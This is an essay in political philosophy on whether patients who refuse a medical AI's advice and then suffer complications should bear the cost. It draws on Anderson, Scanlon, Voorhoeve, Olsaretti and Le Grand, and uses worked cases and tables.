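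Anderson would instead guarantee all law-abiding citizens the social conditions of their freedom, whatever they have chosen. She keeps the cost down by limiting which goods the guarantee covers, not by asking who was careless. Others would presumably pay to treat Joan's infection but wouldn't refund the holiday she missed because of it.

AI makes the strict version harsher. In 1981 few patients could have found out which of two similar operations was riskier for them, so a bad result was usually brute luck. If an AI can tell them, the same result becomes option luck. Anderson describes a similar effect of insurance. Once people can buy it on fair terms, an uninsured loss counts as the result of their own gamble. An AI that warned Joan about every icy step, loose rug and possibly spoiled prawn could turn nearly all her accidents into option luck. But nobody can act on that many warnings, just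 as a poor family can't insure itself against everything.

### How much did refusing add?

Even if we accept the strict version, Joan's choice added only 10 percentage points to her risk. She faced a 20% risk, and would have faced a 10% risk if she had followed the advice.

Suppose 100 patients refuse the advice, as she did, and 20 of them get the infection. If they had all accepted it, 10 would have got it. How many of the 20 would have escaped depends on how far the two operations would infect the same people:

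| Overlap between the two risks | Infected after refusing | Would have been infected anyway | Spared by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused operation would infect only people whom the chosen one also infects | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| The risks are independent | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| The two operations never infect the same person | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The complete overlap in the top row is plausible if infection depends mainly on a patient's immune system. In that case, half of the infected patients would have been infected anyway, and nobody can tell which half. With less overlap, refusing harmed more of the infected patients but also spared some patients who would otherwise have been infected. In every row, the refusals led to 10 more infections overall.

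This limits what the hospital could fairly charge the patients. If each infection costs £30,000 to treat, the refusals cost the hospital an extra £300,000. Charging every infected refuser the full cost would bring in £600,000, twice the extra cost. So even on the strict version, the hospital should charge each of them no more than £15,000.

It could also charge all 100 refusers £3,000 before their operations and treat any infections free. *Egalitarianism, option luck* discusses a similar scheme, in which everyone who takes part in a risky activity pays a tax to compensate the unlucky ones. This seems fairly reasonable for smoking or mountaineering, but it would amount to a ban on small bets because, as Ronald Dworkin observed, nobody would gamble if the winners had to share their winnings with the losers. Joan's choice is more like mountaineering. She didn't choose the riskier operation in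 the hope of doing better than the other patients, so sharing the cost with them wouldn't defeat her purpose.

### The hazardous waste case

Scanlon's own answer relies on an imaginary town with hazardous waste in an illegal dump near people's homes. If the officials leave it there, it will seep into the water supply, so they have to dig it up and move it. They choose a remote new site, fence off both places and put up large warning signs. They wet the waste down and carry it in covered trucks when few people are about. Enough chemicals will still escape to damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who go near, so the officials warn everyone to stay indoors. Scanlon considers four people who are exposed anyway:

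- A man never hears the warning, despite the newspapers, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears it but doesn't take it seriously. She sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to see what is going on.
- Another woman has an outdoor project that she cares about a great deal, and the weather is perfect for it. She knows the danger, considers her age and health, and decides that the project is worth the risk.
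- A man hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

By stipulation, the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so none of these people has a valid complaint, though philosophers disagree about why.

On the Forfeiture view, the woman who climbed the fence gave up her right to complain when she knowingly passed up the chance to stay safe. This isn't a penalty for foolishness, since the view applies equally to the woman with the project, who made a reasonable decision. The man on his walk gave up nothing, and he has no complaint only because reaching him would have been too burdensome.

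On Scanlon's Value of Choice account, a warning, like a fence, is one way to make injuries less likely. The test is whether the officials put people in a good enough position. They did this for the woman who climbed the fence by giving her the information and an easy way to stay safe. The case of the forgetful man supports this account, because he never decided to take a risk but seems as responsible for his injury as she is for hers.

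One argument for the Forfeiture view is that if someone could very easily have avoided a harm, it is hard to see how she could object to a rule that leaves her to bear it. Scanlon replies that people assess rules in advance, knowing that they sometimes choose badly, even when they realize it at the time, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

On the Forfeiture view, Joan's hospital mainly has to show that she was competent and knew what she was turning down. On Scanlon's account, it also has to show that she chose under good enough conditions. She might object that a nurse gave her the figures ten minutes before the anaesthetic, or that nobody was there to answer her questions.

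How good the conditions for a choice have to be depends partly on how hard they are to improve. Scanlon thinks people can reasonably reject rules that hold them to choices made in very bad conditions that others could easily have improved. Good AI systems make many improvements easy. A leaflet may once have been all that a patient could reasonably ask for, but it may not be enough if the hospital's AI could answer all her questions before she decides.

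### Voorhoeve's three policies

Voorhoeve turns the waste case into a choice between policies. Under the policy he calls Inform Everyone, the officials send the whole town a plain warning. The warning makes one woman so curious that she visits the site and gets severe, incurable emphysema. Under Vivid Warning, they spend more on each leaflet and use alarming pictures, which keep even her indoors. But the leaflets no longer reach everyone, and a man who misses the warning goes for a walk and gets emphysema instead. The officials know that one person will get emphysema under each policy, but not who it will be.

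Voorhoeve expects most people to choose Inform Everyone, because the woman could have avoided the harm and the man couldn't. He cites several studies in which people gave priority to preventing unavoidable harms. But he argues that the Value of Choice account can't explain this preference, because choice has only instrumental value here and the plain warning made the woman less safe. Scanlon replies that such warnings are useful to people in general. Voorhoeve thinks the officials can't rely on that when they already know one person will react badly.

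The Forfeiture view does explain the preference, and Voorhoeve defends it against two of Scanlon's objections. The first is the case of the forgetful man. Voorhoeve says a defender can accept that people may forfeit their right to complain through negligence as well as through a conscious choice. The second is that a long-term contract shouldn't bind a 14-year-old, even though he could have refused to sign it. A defender can answer that 14-year-olds typically lack the experience and self-control that make it reasonable to expect people to look after themselves.

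Voorhoeve's own objection is stronger. Suppose Vivid Warning is no longer possible, but the officials can adopt a policy he calls Low Emissions, doing the work under a cover so that exposure causes only a week's cough. The curious woman stays at home because there is nothing to see, but the cover uses up some of the money for warnings, so the man misses his warning and gets the cough. On the Forfeiture view, he can complain about his cough, but she couldn't complain about the emphysema she would get under Inform Everyone. A defender of that view would therefore have to choose Inform Everyone, which prevents his cough but lets her get emphysema.

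Voorhoeve proposes judging people's situations by the "potential value" of their opportunities. If someone is informed and capable of choosing well, the potential value depends on what she can get and how likely she is to choose it. If someone can't reasonably be expected to avoid a harm, only the result counts. To use invented numbers, a long, healthy life might be worth 100, a life with emphysema 20, and a healthy life with one week's cough 98. Under Inform Everyone, the woman could have the long, healthy life but is strongly tempted to do what will give her emphysema, so her situation might be worth 60.

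| Policy | The man | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | 100 | 60 |
| Vivid Warning | 20 | 95 |
| Low Emissions | 98 | 100 |

The worse-off person has 60 under Inform Everyone, 20 under Vivid Warning and 98 under Low Emissions, so Low Emissions is best and Vivid Warning is worst. The ranking would be the same if the 60 were any other number between 20 and 98. In closer cases, the officials would need to know how much a temptation reduces the value of someone's options, and Voorhoeve gives no formula for that.

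An AI could sometimes avoid the choice between the two kinds of warning. If it could tell which patients would ignore plain figures, it could show the pictures only to them and give everyone else the figures. This would protect both the man and the woman, though she might fairly object to the hospital working out how to frighten her in particular.

### Replies and further objections

Zofia Stemplowska criticises both philosophers in *Harmful Choices* (2013) for trying to explain the significance of choice by its value, or potential value, to the person who has it. In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon argues that Voorhoeve's example really raises a problem about how contractualism should deal with risk. Joan's hospital faces the same problem. A rule that makes refusers pay for their own infections may look fair to 100 people who each face an extra 10% risk, but much less fair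 to one of them who is in hospital with the infection and a £15,000 bill. Contractualists have to decide which of these points of view counts.

Serena Olsaretti raises a different objection in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). She argues that the most distinctive version of Scanlon's account is at best incomplete, because it can justify only a limited range of the burdens people are left with. If Scanlon adds enough to cover the rest, his account may no longer differ from a plausible version of the Forfeiture view.

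Joan's bill shows how such a gap might arise. The value of choice explains why the hospital should let her choose her operation. But the hospital could also treat any infection free, which would be better for her than the choice alone. So something else has to explain why she should pay. An obvious explanation is that she knowingly turned down the safer operation, but that is the Forfeiture view.

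Scanlon's *Reply to Serena Olsaretti* (2013) explains how the value of choice is supposed to help justify principles, institutions and policies. This suggests another possible reason for making Joan pay for her own treatment. A policy has to be justifiable to everyone it affects, including the people who would pay if she didn't, and paying for treatment after every refusal might cost them too much. This reason doesn't depend on her having given up a right.

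These explanations differ when helping her is cheap. If her treatment cost each taxpayer a penny, Scanlon could say that they ought to pay it. On the Forfeiture view, she would have no grounds for complaint if they refused, though they might still choose to pay out of kindness.

### Four patients who refused

The views are easier to compare if we consider why people refuse. Suppose four more patients turn down the safer operation, and all of them get the infection:

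- Colin gets the AI's comparison on his phone, swipes it away unread and picks the operation with the earlier date.
- Diana reads the comparison but doesn't believe it, because the company that supplies the AI also makes the implant it recommends. In fact, the advice was honest.
- Ines knows that the AI chooses better than she does, but she wants to decide for herself what happens to her body. She studies the medical evidence for a week and gets it wrong.
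- Pavel reads very little English, and the hospital's app shows him a page of English text with two buttons at the bottom.

The table shows whether each of them seems to have a claim to help with the extra cost.

| Patient | Strict luck egalitarianism | Forfeiture view | Value of Choice account | Voorhoeve's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | No | Depends on whether negligence counts | Not if the hospital did enough to get his attention | A weak one, if he was likely to ignore the message |
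| Diana | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if she had no way to check the advice | Yes, if nobody could reasonably expect her to trust it |
| Ines | No | No | Depends on how strong her reasons were | A weak one at most |
| Pavel | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless informing him would have cost too much | Yes |

Whether Colin can complain may depend on how the Forfeiture view is defined. Olsaretti describes it as letting people bear burdens if and only if they actively chose them. Colin didn't know about the extra risk, so on that definition he can complain. On Voorhoeve's more flexible version, his negligence may be enough to rule out a complaint.

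Scanlon gives an example much like Colin's, in which a man at a climbing gym signs a waiver without reading it carefully because he is trying to impress the woman he is talking to. Scanlon thinks the waiver can still count against him if he should have understood what he was signing. But whether it does may depend on how much is at stake for him and how much it would burden others to disregard such waivers. When the stakes are very high, perhaps only a conscious and explicit decision gives people enough protection. A hospital can't reasonably treat a swipe on a phone as consent to double the risk of a serious infection when it could easily have asked Colin to say what he was turning down. I think he should get his treatment, though he alone is to blame for not reading the message.

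Diana did nothing wrong. In *An Argument for All Luck Egalitarianism*, Knight contrasts Stephanie, who made a good choice that turned out exceptionally badly, with Fiona, who made a bad one. Diana is more like Stephanie and Colin is more like Fiona, but a strict luck egalitarian will probably say that both just had bad option luck. That is a good reason to doubt the strict version. Diana could reply that she had no reason to anticipate the extra risk, since she heard about it only from a source with a financial interest in her decision. In any case, the hospital and the company gave her that reason for distrust and could have removed it by letting an independent doctor check the recommendation, so it seems fair for them to pay.

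Pavel is like the man who never heard the warning. Although he pressed a button, he had no real opportunity to choose the safer operation. The hospital, unlike the town officials, had not done all it reasonably could, because an AI could have translated the page for almost nothing.

### Does Ines deserve more help than Colin?

Ines refused for a representative reason, since she wanted her treatment to reflect her own judgment. Scanlon's lecture on health care offers some support for treating her more generously than Colin. Scanlon denies that people lose their claim to care whenever they could have avoided an injury. People could avoid some injuries by not riding motorcycles, and others by never walking near traffic. He thinks whether they should keep their claim depends on how strong their reasons are for engaging in the activity. Ines's wish to decide what happens to her own body is a much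 better reason than Colin's wish not to read a message.

But Ines's reason also counts against her, because the choice was worth more to her than to Colin, and so the hospital gave her more by offering it. She is like the woman with the outdoor project, who got what she wanted and knew what might go wrong. If the hospital also pays for Ines's infection, other patients may ask why they should pay for her self-expression when nobody is paying for theirs.

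Ines could have made up her own mind and still chosen the safer operation, but people who decide for themselves will sometimes get it wrong. A promise to support patients' decisions only when those decisions match the AI's advice wouldn't be worth much to her.

A more practical difficulty is that hospitals would have to find out why people refused. Colin would soon learn to say that he had wanted to decide for himself. Officials would then have to judge how sincerely and carefully each patient had thought about the decision. Anderson objects to luck egalitarianism partly because it leads to such demeaning and intrusive judgments.

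A health system would do better to give more support to certain kinds of choice, whatever a particular patient's motives. Many people have strong personal reasons to decide where to give birth or whether to have more chemotherapy, so the system could cover the consequences of those choices generously. Few people feel as strongly about which of two knee operations they have. This rule would sometimes help someone like Colin and disappoint someone like Ines, but it would spare them both an interview about their motives. Even for knee operations, I would treat everybody's infection and argue only about the smaller costs.

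### Penalties for refusing

The economist Julian Le Grand has argued for taking people's risky behaviour into account when deciding who is eligible for state-funded health care. Scanlon finds this harsh but not wholly implausible, though he thinks Le Grand exaggerates the importance of choice. In Scanlon's example, kidneys for transplant are scarce, and a government announces that people whose own behaviour leads to kidney failure will have lower priority. Some people will change their behaviour, so fewer will need a kidney. The policy also has the advantage over a lottery that people can protect their place in the queue by how they live.

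The kidney argument depends on a real shortage and a penalty that people know about and can respond to. Neither condition holds for most of the patients who refused. The hospital can treat all their infections if someone pays. Pavel couldn't have responded to a penalty he couldn't read about. Colin might have read his message if he had known he could lose money, but he might also have swiped away the warning about the penalty.

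A penalty could have changed Diana's decision, and that is a reason to worry about it, because it would have pushed her to follow advice from a company with a conflict of interest. If the AI had been recommending the wrong implant, patients like her would have been among the first to avoid it, and their results could have exposed the mistake.

Penalties can also fall on people who were right to refuse. Suppose the AI recommends the safer operation to 90 patients in 100 and the riskier one, by mistake, to the other 10. If those 10 all refuse, they cut their risk of infection from 20% to 10%, but on average one of them will still be infected. An insurer that penalised everyone who refused advice and then fell ill would penalise that patient for making the better choice. For penalties to be fair, the insurer would have to show in each case that the AI's advice had been better for the patient,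 and patients would need to see enough of the AI's records to dispute this.

Charging everyone who declines the advice £3,000 beforehand spares the unlucky ones a ruinous bill. But a rich patient could easily pay that to decide for herself, while a poor one would have to do as the AI said. The poor patient would still be formally free to choose, much as American doctors are free to prescribe more than NarxCare advises. Calling the charge a discount for patients who follow the advice wouldn't help if the insurer had first raised everyone's premium by £3,000. Linking the charge to income would be fairer, though it would still discourage people like Diana.

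Few of these penalties would have appealed even to governments that are fairly tough on the poor. Anderson, writing in 1999, remarks that Rakowski's rules are considerably harsher than those of the United States, which did not ration health care based on fault at the time.

### People without a good adviser

Suppose Joan's cousin has the same bad knee, but his hospital has no AI. His surgeon gives him the riskier operation out of habit, and he gets the same infection. He never had a chance to decline the extra risk, so his infection was brute luck. A strict luck egalitarian would have other people pay for his treatment but not for Joan's, which would leave him better protected than she is because nobody had given him good advice.

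That might tempt people to avoid advice they expected to ignore. A luck egalitarian can answer that someone who deliberately stays ignorant is also gambling. But this makes it harder to say which kind of luck a person has had when good advice costs money. The cousin took a gamble if he could have subscribed to an excellent medical AI for £20 a month but spent the money on films. If he needed the money for food, he is like Anderson's family with too little insurance, and it would be cruel to call his infection the result of his own choice.

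Even people with enough money may not know which AI to trust. Anderson reports an argument by Richard Arneson that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for how responsible they are, because foresight, self-confidence and strength of will depend partly on genes and partly on having decent parents. The ability to recognise a good adviser probably depends on the same things. For example, someone whose parents taught her to ask who profits from a recommendation is less likely to pick a pension app because she likes its logo.

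Scanlon's account deals with unequal access more directly, because he asks how good people's alternatives were as well as whether they chose freely. He imagines a fairly equal society that offers a bonus for working overtime. People who prefer more leisure end up with less money, but they had two good alternatives and have no grounds for complaint. He contrasts this with an economy in which some people start out so badly placed that they are unlikely to make the choices that would help them escape. Their choices may be just as voluntary, but giving them those choices doesn't do enough for them.

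Giving everyone the same good AI would bring patients closer to the position of the overtime workers. But under strict luck egalitarianism, it would also reduce what others owed them. A government could save money by handing out an excellent medical AI and then refusing to treat the infections of anyone who ignored it. On Scanlon's account, the government would first have to show that the AI was as much help as each of these people could reasonably ask for. That would be hard to show for a frightened man of 80 who has never trusted a machine and only wanted to talk to a doctor.
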